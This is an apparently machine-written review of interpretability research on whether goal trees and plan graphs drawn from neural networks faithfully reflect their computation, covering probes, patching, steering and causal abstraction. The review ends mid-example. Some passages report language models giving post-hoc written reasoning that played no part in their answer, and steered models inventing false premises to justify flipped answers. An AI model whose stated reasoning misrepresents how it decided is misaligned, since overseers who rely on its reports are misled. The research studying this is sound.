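# Faithfulness of extracted goal and plan structures to what a neural network actually computes

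## Goal trees, plan graphs and what it means for one to be faithful

A goal-subgoal representation describes a system's behaviour as a goal, the intermediate goals that serve it, and the steps that reach them. Cognitive science and classical artificial intelligence have long treated planning as a search through a tree of this kind. Researchers now describe neural networks this way too, using trees, graphs or causal diagrams, to try to learn what a network will do next and why. They have to choose a method for turning the numbers that make up the network, or its output, into a diagram. The result may match the process that produced the behaviour, or it may only be a plausible account that fits the behaviour.

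A neural network turns its input, such as a board position or a sentence, into a long list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the final list determines the output, such as a move or the next word. The numbers in the intermediate lists are the network's activations. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate list for each token position at every layer. An investigator can therefore study what information the activations carry at a specific place, such as layer 15 at the last token before the answer begins. The model produces one token at a time, using all the text so far, so it computes the activations at one position before it produces any later word.

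### Where the diagrams come from

Some diagrams come straight from activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. For each square they used the activations at that square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. An arrow marks each predicted push. For one box B and one target T, in an invented position, the result looks like this:

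```
.    .    .    .    .
.    B→   →    ↓    .
.    .    .    ↓    .
.    .    .    T    .
```

On real boards the arrows usually join into paths from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow.

Written reasoning is another source. Many language models write a reasoning trace, a stretch of text in which they work through the problem, before they answer or act. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, and gave each trace to a second model, GPT-5, which listed every move the trace considered. One of their examples is the nested list `[[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]]`, which unfolds into a tree:

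```
current board
├─ own move (2,4)
│  ├─ opponent replies (1,3)
│  └─ opponent replies (2,2)
└─ own move (0,3)
```

Human annotators drew trees from a sample of traces, and GPT-5's trees closely matched theirs. This suggests that GPT-5's trees accurately represent the text of the traces, but it doesn't show whether the moves in the text affected the move the model made. The formula that best predicted the model's choices ignored everything below the top row of the tree.

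The remaining source is behaviour alone. The method in *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (2026) starts from a finished recording of an agent clicking through applications. A language model cuts the recording into stretches and attaches a summary of intent to each, roughly like this:

```
click search bar, type, press enter   →  submit a query
click sunglasses, click "add"         →  put the sunglasses in the basket
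```

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) divides recorded demonstrations into subgoals by fixed rules, without looking inside the agent. For instance, a new subgoal begins when a click lands in a new region of the screen or when navigation changes to data entry. The output is always a chain of subgoals, because a tree or a graph would need richer recordings or notes from the user. The extracted structure therefore depends on the extractor as well as on whoever did the clicking.

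An extracted graph can also depend heavily on the task. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025), a learner plays a small crafting game, experiments with the objects in it, and discovers that a pickaxe requires wood and stone. The resulting graph correctly describes the game. Any player who makes a pickaxe must first collect wood and stone, whatever happens inside that player's brain or network, so graphs drawn from different players' behaviour will be the same.

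### One tree, three mechanisms

Suppose an agent in a small maze has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. It does so every time, and an observer draws the obvious tree:

```
reach the treasure
└─ open the door
   └─ fetch the key
```

At least three different mechanisms could lie behind these runs.

The agent might store a subgoal. Some of its activations would represent "key" at first and "door" once it has the key, and the rest of the network would compute steps towards whatever those activations currently represent.

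The network might instead have a table of reflexes: if there is a key on the map, step towards it; if the key is in hand and the door is shut, step towards the door; if nothing is left to pick up or open, step towards the treasure. Each rule responds to the present situation, and no part of the network represents an aim.

Or the agent might be a language model whose activations determine its next move before it writes anything, through some habit left over from training. It then writes, "The treasure is behind a locked door, so I should get the key," but this text has no influence on the move.

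The tree predicts every step that all three agents will take in the ordinary maze, and it matches what the language model writes almost word for word. More runs in the same maze will not help tell the agents apart, but changing the maze does help to some extent. If the door is removed and the key stays where it was, the reflex agent still goes for the key, because its line about keys does not mention doors. An agent that works out its subgoal from the treasure goes straight to the treasure. But an agent with a stored subgoal could equally have taken it from a fixed list (key, then door, then treasure), in which case it would fetch the useless key just as the reflex agent does.

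Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through text-based grids. With the door in place, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. This behaviour fits neither a pure reflex, which would have fetched the key every time, nor reasoning backwards from the goal, which would never have taken the agent out of its way for the key. The researchers conjecture that training had left an association between keys and progress in games, which the instructions did not always override. The tree fits the runs with a door perfectly but does not represent this association.

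### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for the difference come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which credits earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. An interpretation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An interpretation can have either property without the other.

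A test of faithfulness should therefore not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. If people could judge whether the explanation matched the network, they would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. Usefulness is not a good test either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users do their task by showing them when the model was right, but would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

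They also identify an assumption behind much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The treasure agents are a counterexample, at least within the ordinary maze. Requiring the same predictions on every possible input, including doorless mazes, is still too weak, since two programs can sort every list correctly by quite different methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps of the explanation also match the network's intermediate activations. Explanatory faithfulness is what matters for goal trees, because subgoals are intermediate steps and outputs alone do not determine them.

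A plausible account that is not faithful is often a post-hoc rationalization, meaning that it fits a decision but played no part in producing it. The language model in the maze gave one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the narrower phrase "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where a model's answer is fixed before its written reasoning begins. The written reasoning can still be a true report of the earlier computation, but it was not that computation, so somebody has to check it against other evidence.

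Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness should be judged by degree, as whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or over a given range of inputs. They think no explanation can meet a strict yes-or-no standard, because any explanation simplifies and so will always differ from the model on some inputs, which critics will always find.

### Four claims, and the evidence for each

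A person who offers the key-door-treasure tree as a description of a network may be claiming any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The content is decodable: "fetch the key" is recoverable from the activations.
2. The content is causally used: changing it changes the behaviour in the way the tree predicts.
3. The links are right: the network is after the key because of the door, and after the door because of the treasure.
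4. Nothing important is left out: no other process does a large share of the work.

Probes test decodability. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen property from a network's activations. An investigator runs the agent many times, saves the activations, labels each set with the property ("heading for the key", "heading for the door"), fits the classifier, and tests it on fresh runs. In the simplest version, the linear probe, each label $k$ has a list of weights $w_k$, and the probe picks the label with the highest score $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of activations.

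A probe can accurately predict subgoals from the activations of an agent that has none. The reflex agent's input includes the fact that the key is not yet in hand, and in the ordinary maze that fact determines which subgoal a person would assign. A probe on the agent's activations might therefore output "current subgoal: key" almost without error. Bush and colleagues addressed this problem by also training probes on the raw Sokoban board, which did far worse than probes on the activations. A weak probe's failure also doesn't show that the information is absent. On 11 × 11 grids, Arghal and colleagues could identify the contents of 75.7% of cells with a small two-layer network as the probe, but only 39.1% with a linear one. However, some of a more powerful probe's success may come from computation the probe does itself.

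Even a perfect probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a tiny network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three internal units, holding $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the middle unit, and the other two don't affect it. A probe recovers $i+j$ perfectly, so an investigator might well conclude, wrongly, that the network first adds $i$ and $j$ and then adds $k$.

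To find out whether a network causally uses a representation, one has to change the representation and observe the effect. Activation patching does this by replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that sums three numbers. They run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers with the corresponding activation from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the tiny network above, the same swap in the unit that holds $i+j$ would leave the output at 6. Causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple diagram truly describes a complicated system, is based on comparing such swaps in the system with the same swaps in the diagram.

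In the maze, the investigator would take activations from a run in which the agent is heading for the door and patch them into the start of another run. If the agent then walks to the locked door without the key, the stored-subgoal account has passed a serious test. Patching can show that the activations at a location affect behavior on the inputs tried. A patch with no effect is much weaker evidence that they don't, because the network may carry the same information in several places. Arghal and colleagues changed their agent's choice of action only when they patched all layers at once, and only at certain positions. Patching single layers at positions where their probes had worked did nothing. They regard the causal role of the decoded information as an open question.

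Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component, or sets it to zero, and checks what stops working. Erasure, the version that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, deletes the supposedly important words from the input and checks whether the decision changes. Ablation can show that some behaviour depends on a component, but not what the component represents, since an agent with enough damage anywhere will stop fetching keys.

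Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the network towards some content. A common recipe averages the activations over runs that end in one decision, subtracts the average over runs that end in the other, and uses the difference $w$:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

Here $x$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Cox and colleagues found $w$ at the last token before a model's reasoning began, on questions with two possible answers. It predicted the final answer well on three of their four tasks, with scores between 0.81 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most, which is consistent with the model not yet having worked out the answer. Pushing along $w$ often flipped the answer, and the written reasoning sometimes invented a premise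 to support the new one. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its conclusion on that.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, obtained a similar result with two models trained to reason at length. The models had to decide whether to call a software tool, and steering flipped between 7% and 79% of their decisions, depending on model and benchmark. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

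Both groups ran controls, because steering hard enough in any direction can disrupt a model's answers. Cox and colleagues found that random directions of equal length flipped fewer answers, though not a negligible number. Esakkiraja and colleagues got no flips from a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task. These results show that steering along this direction can change the outcome, but not that the network relies on the direction without steering, or that its ordinary reasoning is rationalization as often as its steered reasoning is. Cox and colleagues also caution that they steered at every token, including those that state the answer, so part of the effect may be a direct bias on the final words.

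The best layer for reading a subgoal need not be the best layer for changing it. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visit coloured locations in a set order. In the grid-world version, a linear probe could read the current subgoal from the middle layers through to the last. Small controllers that modify the activations, one for each subgoal, worked best in the middle layers. Switching them on in the right order made the network complete sequences it had never seen in training. This is good evidence that the network can act on subgoals, but a layer's having the best probe score is not enough to show that the plan is held there.

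Testing a link requires more than one piece of the diagram, and for language models the pieces are often features. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or idea. Researchers find features with sparse dictionary methods, which rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features in general to subatomic particles, which are also unseen entities that researchers posit to explain what they observe. A feature can show that a recognisable pattern is active at a given layer and token. It does not show that its label is correct, since somebody chose the label after looking at examples, or that later layers use the feature.

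We can test a link between two such pieces by changing one and observing the other. This test is needed because a diagram can have every node right but the links wrong. If we move the treasure to the near side of the door, or edit the activations that represent it, "fetch the key" should disappear. If we edit "fetch the key" instead, the steps should change but the treasure should remain the goal. The fixed-list agent causally uses its stored subgoal, but it fails the test because the key stays first on its list wherever the treasure goes.

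The hardest claim to establish is that the diagram leaves out nothing important, because the evidence has to cover things the investigator did not think of. One approach is to disable every part of the network that does not appear in the diagram and see how much of the behaviour remains. Another is to use the diagram to predict behaviour under conditions that were not used to draw it, and count the wrong predictions. In Arghal and colleagues' doorless grids, the wrong predictions were the 17% of runs in which the agent picked up a key even though there was no door to open.

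## Theory: when a simple diagram truly describes a network

The theory of causal abstraction lets investigators turn a claim such as "this agent is after the key" into predictions about what will happen when someone edits the agent's activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a general version for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, since each number in it follows from the input and the weights by known arithmetic. But nobody can understand a network from that arithmetic, so we need simpler descriptions and a standard that rules out plausible but unfounded ones.

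### Two causal models and a translation between them

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are the input, the activations and the output. A diagram is also a causal model, with far fewer variables. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program or algorithm can be written as a causal model, so the theory applies to almost any account of an agent's decisions that is precise enough to run.

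For the agent that fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a treasure, the diagram might be:

```
key held? door open?  →  current subgoal  →  next move

↑

layout of the maze
```

One rule sets the current subgoal to "key" if the agent has no key, "door" if it has the key and the door is shut, and "treasure" otherwise. Another rule sets the next move to a step towards the current subgoal's location in the maze.

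To compare the diagram with the network, an investigator needs a translation between them, usually called an alignment. The alignment specifies which activations correspond to each variable and which patterns of those activations count as each value. For example, a group of twelve units, L, might correspond to the current subgoal, with some patterns in L counting as "key", others as "door" and others as "treasure". The diagram leaves out activations that correspond to no variable.

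The theory then requires two procedures to give the same result. In one, the investigator intervenes on the network, for example by setting L to a "door" pattern, lets the network run, and translates its state into the diagram's terms. In the other, the investigator translates the intervention first, into "set the current subgoal to door", and then runs the diagram. In symbols:

$$\tau(\text{network under } i) = \text{diagram under } \omega(i)$$

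Here $i$ is the intervention on the network, $\omega$ translates interventions, and $\tau$ translates states. If the equation holds for every intervention that $\omega$ can translate, the diagram is a causal abstraction of the network. Matching the agent's ordinary behaviour covers only the case where $i$ sets the input and does nothing else.

This standard is all-or-nothing. With large language models, researchers aim for an approximate version and measure how closely the diagram and the network agree.

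### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual measure relies on activation patching. The investigator patches activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, makes the same swap in the diagram, and checks whether the outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all pairs of inputs, though researchers usually have to settle for a random sample. For $n$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, it is:

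$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,D(b_j,\ G \leftarrow s_j) = N(b_j,\ L \leftarrow s_j)\,\big]$$

$D(b, G \leftarrow s)$ is the diagram's output on the base when its variable $G$ takes the value it has on the source. $N(b, L \leftarrow s)$ is the network's output on the base when $L$ takes the value it has on the source. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

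This calculation for the maze uses invented numbers. Two agents reach the treasure in every ordinary run, and the diagram correctly predicts every move each one makes. One stores a subgoal in L, and the other has only a table of reflexes. The investigator picks 100 pairs of runs, each made up of a base run and a source run in a different maze. In the base run, the agent does not have the key yet. In the source run, it has the key and is heading for the door.

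In one pair, the base maze has its key to the west and its door to the east, and the source maze has its door to the north. After the swap, the diagram's current subgoal is "door" but its layout is still that of the base maze, so it predicts a step east. The agent with a stored subgoal steps east. The reflex agent steps north, because each of its rules reads the maze directly and produces a finished move, so the activations that the investigator took for a subgoal hold "north". The reflex agent gives the predicted move only when both doors lie in the same direction, as they do in 23 of the pairs.

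| Agent | Correct predictions in ordinary runs | Matching swaps | Accuracy under swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored subgoal | 100% | 92 of 100 | 0.92 |
| Reflex table | 100% | 23 of 100 | 0.23 |

Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe an actual network with a similar fault, small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. One hidden unit holds $0.45p + 0.05q$, the other holds $0.05p + 0.5q$, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1. It is correct on all four possible inputs. The proposed diagram has one variable for $p$ and one for $q$. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 0), and we copy the unit that supposedly holds $p$ from the source run into the base run. The diagram then has $p = 1$ and $q = 1$, so it predicts "true", but the units add up to only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the network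 outputs "false". The sum falls short because, when both inputs really are 1, each unit gets another 0.05 from the other input.

Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an accuracy of 81.25%, compared with 75% for a network that always outputs "false". A single training step on one such swap raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answers to ordinary inputs, so the two versions differ only in their internal computation.

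The choice of pairs matters as much in the maze. In all 100 base mazes, the key and the door were in different directions. If they had been in the same direction in 60 of the mazes, an agent unaffected by the swap would have scored 0.60. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, in a diagram with many variables, swapping each with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5.

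Asiaee also gives a margin of error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate from $n$ independently drawn pairs is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true average. For 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.136, so the invented score of 0.92 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.78. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take 738 pairs. The formula assumes that the investigator fixes the number of pairs in advance, and it does not cover kinds of mazes missing from the sample.

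In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to larger networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their diagram is a tree that works out the logical relation between matching phrases and combines these relations into an answer for the whole sentence. A model based on BERT, an early language model, got 88% of a hard test set right, and swaps showed that it partially had the tree's structure. A weaker model, with 46% accuracy, showed no such structure.

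### Why a passing diagram can have rivals

Suppose the stored-subgoal agent had matched all 100 swaps. We could relabel L as "key held?" (no or yes) and change the rule for the next move to "without the key, go to the key; with it, go to the door if the door is shut". The new diagram predicts the same result for every swap, but it describes an agent that tracks what it is carrying and has no subgoal. To tell the two diagrams apart, the investigator could copy L from a run in which the door is already open. The subgoal diagram then predicts a step towards the treasure, while the key-held diagram predicts a step towards the door, which is still shut in the base maze.

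Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched systematically for rival explanations. They trained networks so small that they could list all, or nearly all, of the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, so they asked which one the network used, and where in the network.

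They tried both common strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs when run on its own, and then interpret its units as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for units that behave like its variables when their values are swapped with those from another input. They tested only two algorithms, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 different alignments in total.

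The problem got worse in bigger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

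Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. If a network computes a value in one layer and copies it to the next, swaps will succeed at both layers, and both alignments are correct. A circuit that works on its own may show only that the network has spare capacity, because the test removes everything else and doesn't measure what the circuit contributes when the network is whole. Two different algorithms that both pass every swap in the same network are harder to reconcile. Preferring the simplest explanation did not settle which one was right, because no single candidate was clearly the simplest.

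### Alignments that do the work themselves

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to whole units. But networks often spread information over many units, so researchers usually allow a more flexible alignment. They train a function, the alignment map, that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold the variable. To make a swap, they apply the map to the activations, replace those coordinates with their values from the source run, undo the map, and let the network continue. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be linear.

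Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the test is empty. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output;
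- the network has enough layers and units to line up with the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The maze example shows roughly why the result holds. If every layer retains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the whole maze from the activations and compute the current subgoal. After the swap, the map can compute the move the diagram predicts and set the activations to values that make the network produce it. The diagram then passes every test because the map does the planning.

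Such maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of inputs and report whether the inputs matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, an algorithm that checks each pair for equality separately fitted the early layers much better than the last. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent finding about where the network stores the equalities disappeared. In networks with random, untrained weights, the most complicated map still reached an accuracy of over 80%. One algorithm, which stores the first input unchanged, never scored much above 50% even with non-linear maps. The researchers think their map was too small for it.

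They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as Kristi giving a mango to Juana. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Untrained models could not do the task at all, but non-linear maps still achieved 100% accuracy under swaps in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect results at every stage of training.

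One response is to allow only linear maps, to which the proof does not apply. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map rose over training much as the model's own performance did, as one would hope. But a linear map can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, and there is evidence that networks do encode information this way. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves. One could instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about powerful probes and did not resolve it.

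Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new, so an ordinary held-out test set was not enough to expose the problem. For a maze agent, the equivalent would be to test the map on layouts where the key and the door are in positions it did not see in training. Running the same procedure on an untrained network is another check, and it takes little extra work. If the diagram fits that network equally well, its fit to the trained network is not evidence of planning.

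### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state their assumptions when they make causal claims about networks. They borrow the idea of identification from econometrics, where an effect is identified when the data and the stated assumptions are together enough to determine it. A high score under swaps supports a particular mechanism only if certain assumptions hold, such as that the alignment map found structure in the network and did not create it. Someone who claims that L holds the maze agent's subgoal would also be assuming that the swap did not activate a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs, and that no other component compensated for the change.

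They propose that each paper state in the abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu audited ten prominent papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Eight of the ten used a performance score at least partly in place of such assumptions. In a larger audit of 30 papers, they again report no such sections, and count 19 to 26 papers that made the same substitution, depending on how strictly one reads the coding rules. But the larger audit is weak evidence about missing sections, because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The smaller audit searched the main texts, but one person did all the coding and the papers were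 deliberately selected. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and say that their argument does not depend on how common the problem is.

Lin and Liu also consider objections. Some researchers see interpretability as engineering and make no causal claims, so the rule would not apply to them. Others may think it too early for formal requirements, or worry that authors will paste in boilerplate. That last worry is reasonable, and Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should look for assumptions that could turn out to be false. Listing assumptions does not make a diagram correct, but later researchers can use the list to decide which experiment to run.

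### What makes goal trees difficult

An abstract subgoal such as "fetch the key" applies to every maze and every position of the key, so many different patterns of activations have to count as the same value. An agent might instead store "go to column 2, row 5". In a single maze with a fixed key, swapping activations cannot distinguish the two subgoals. If the investigator copies the activations into a maze where the key is elsewhere, an agent that stores "fetch the key" will go to the key's new position, while an agent that stores a location will still go to column 2, row 5.

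A label can also be too specific. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a philosopher's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, "fetch the brass key" is the wrong label for a subgoal if the agent would have fetched any key.

A subgoal may also be active only briefly. An agent could choose its next destination, work out a route, and then follow the route without still representing the destination. Swapping the subgoal would then redirect the agent at the moment of choice but not two steps later. If the subgoal were active for 2 steps out of 20 (these numbers are also invented) and the investigator averaged over all of them, accuracy might be as low as 0.1 even though the diagram was right about how the agent chooses. The investigator can give the diagram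 a separate variable for each step, but this means searching through many more possible alignments, which makes a good match by luck more likely.

The same process can have several correct trees. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Starting from "walk to the key, pick it up, walk to the door, unlock it, walk to the treasure", one investigator might merge steps to get "key, door, treasure" and another might get "get into the room, take the treasure". Both can be true of the same agent. But if a tree merges so much that it no longer distinguishes having the key from not having it, we can't use it to predict what the agent does at the door.

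Trees with different levels of detail can both describe the same network correctly. But a nested tree, in which the agent wants the key in order to open the door, is incompatible with a fixed list of key, door and treasure. Both predict the same result for every swap of the current subgoal, so even a perfect score on those swaps doesn't test the links between subgoals, whereas an edit to the treasure would.

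### Does there have to be one right diagram?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a definite answer. In their view, a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that this account is unique and that proposed explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. On this view, a rival diagram that passes the current tests is still wrong, and the tests were not good enough. There is also a practical case for this view. The nested tree and the fixed list give different predictions of what the agent will do when there is no door, and someone who has to rely on the agent in new mazes needs to know which is right.

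Méloux and colleagues also describe a pragmatic position, on which an explanation only has to let us predict and control the network, so if two diagrams do this equally well, it doesn't matter which we use. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Since many questions about the inner workings of networks are computationally intractable, we might be unable to find a unique answer even if it existed.

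The comparison with physics is imperfect because no experiment can distinguish the two formulations of mechanics, whereas rival diagrams of a network often predict different results for an untried edit, which an investigator can then test. Much of the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore come from stopping the tests too early. Still, no finite set of swaps can exclude every rival, and there is no reason to exclude a diagram that differs from another only in its level of detail. It is more reasonable to require that all the diagrams that pass the tests imply the same answer to the question being asked.

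## Calibration experiments: networks whose algorithm is known, and how interventions mislead

When several rival diagrams of a network pass the same tests, we can't tell from that network alone which test was too lenient. Researchers therefore also try their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. If a method produces the wrong diagram of such a network, we should trust it less on others. A correct diagram is encouraging, although a network built for testing may be easier to interpret than the ones people care about.

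### Building a network with a known algorithm

The most direct way to get a network whose algorithm is known is to write the algorithm as a program and convert it into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which compute new values at each position separately. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly correspond to these two components.

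One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input x, a, c, x it gives:

```
token              x     a     c     x
is it "x"?         1     0     0     1
fraction so far    1    1/2   1/3   1/2
```

An MLP computes the second row, and an attention head averages it to get the third. The compiler turns each operation into a block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers, and reserves a separate part of the activations for each variable. Anyone who analyses the finished network should find exactly these variables in these places.

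Compiled networks are unrealistic in that most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that a method might do well on these networks simply because almost every nonzero value belongs to the algorithm. To avoid this, they trained more ordinary-looking networks to carry out the same programs.

Gupta and colleagues started from interchange intervention training, which uses swaps as training examples and penalises the network whenever a swap gives a different output from the same swap in the diagram. (Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a single step of it to repair their two-input network.) This method only swaps parts of the network that appear in the diagram, so the diagram can pass every swap even if other parts do some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in output when they swap a part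 that is not in the diagram. They trained until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on a validation set.

InterpBench has 86 of these networks, and 85 of them carry out compiled programs. The last one carries out a simplified version of an algorithm that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Its task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom sat down to lunch, and Tom passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once.

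### How well discovery methods recover the algorithm

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the networks. Each method ranks the connections between components by how strongly they seem to belong to the algorithm. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

On networks whose circuits were known, ACDC, which intervenes on connections and checks how the output changes, did significantly better than three of the other four methods. One of these was subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which components it can mask out. The two had seemed about equally good in an earlier comparison, but that comparison relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, which may themselves be wrong.

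Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of testing it, did poorly. A version that averages the gradients over ten intermediate points did about as well as ACDC, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference between the two. On one network, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores under swaps, and this may have put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. That weakens the claim by Gupta and colleagues that the benchmark is a worst-case test, which they base on the view that a method that fails on such small networks will not succeed on large ones. If the poor scores partly reflect how the networks were made, a method could fail here and still work on an ordinarily trained network. Each network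 also performs only one task, so the benchmark can't show whether a method can pick out one algorithm among many.

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, examined relations between components, which matter for goal trees because the links in a tree are relations. The synthetic network contained critical components, replaceable components, redundant pairs and pairs that mattered in combination. A learning procedure with no access to the design disturbed the components and learned to predict the consequences. It recovered the first three categories but did not reliably recover the pairs that mattered in combination. Simple measures such as weight size could also identify the critical components. This is one preprint about one artificial design, but it suggests that a method can find the right nodes and still miss how they work together.

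### A network that works backwards from its goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to providing a calibrated goal tree. Nobody built the algorithm into this network, but the network is small and the task is clean, so the researchers could check each step of their account.

The network receives the connections of a tree with 16 nodes, then a goal, which is always a leaf (a node with nothing below it), and then the starting node at the top. It has to output the path from the start to the goal. This is a smaller, invented example:

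```
3  (start)
├─ 7
│  ├─ 5
│  │  ├─ 1  (goal)
│  │  └─ 14
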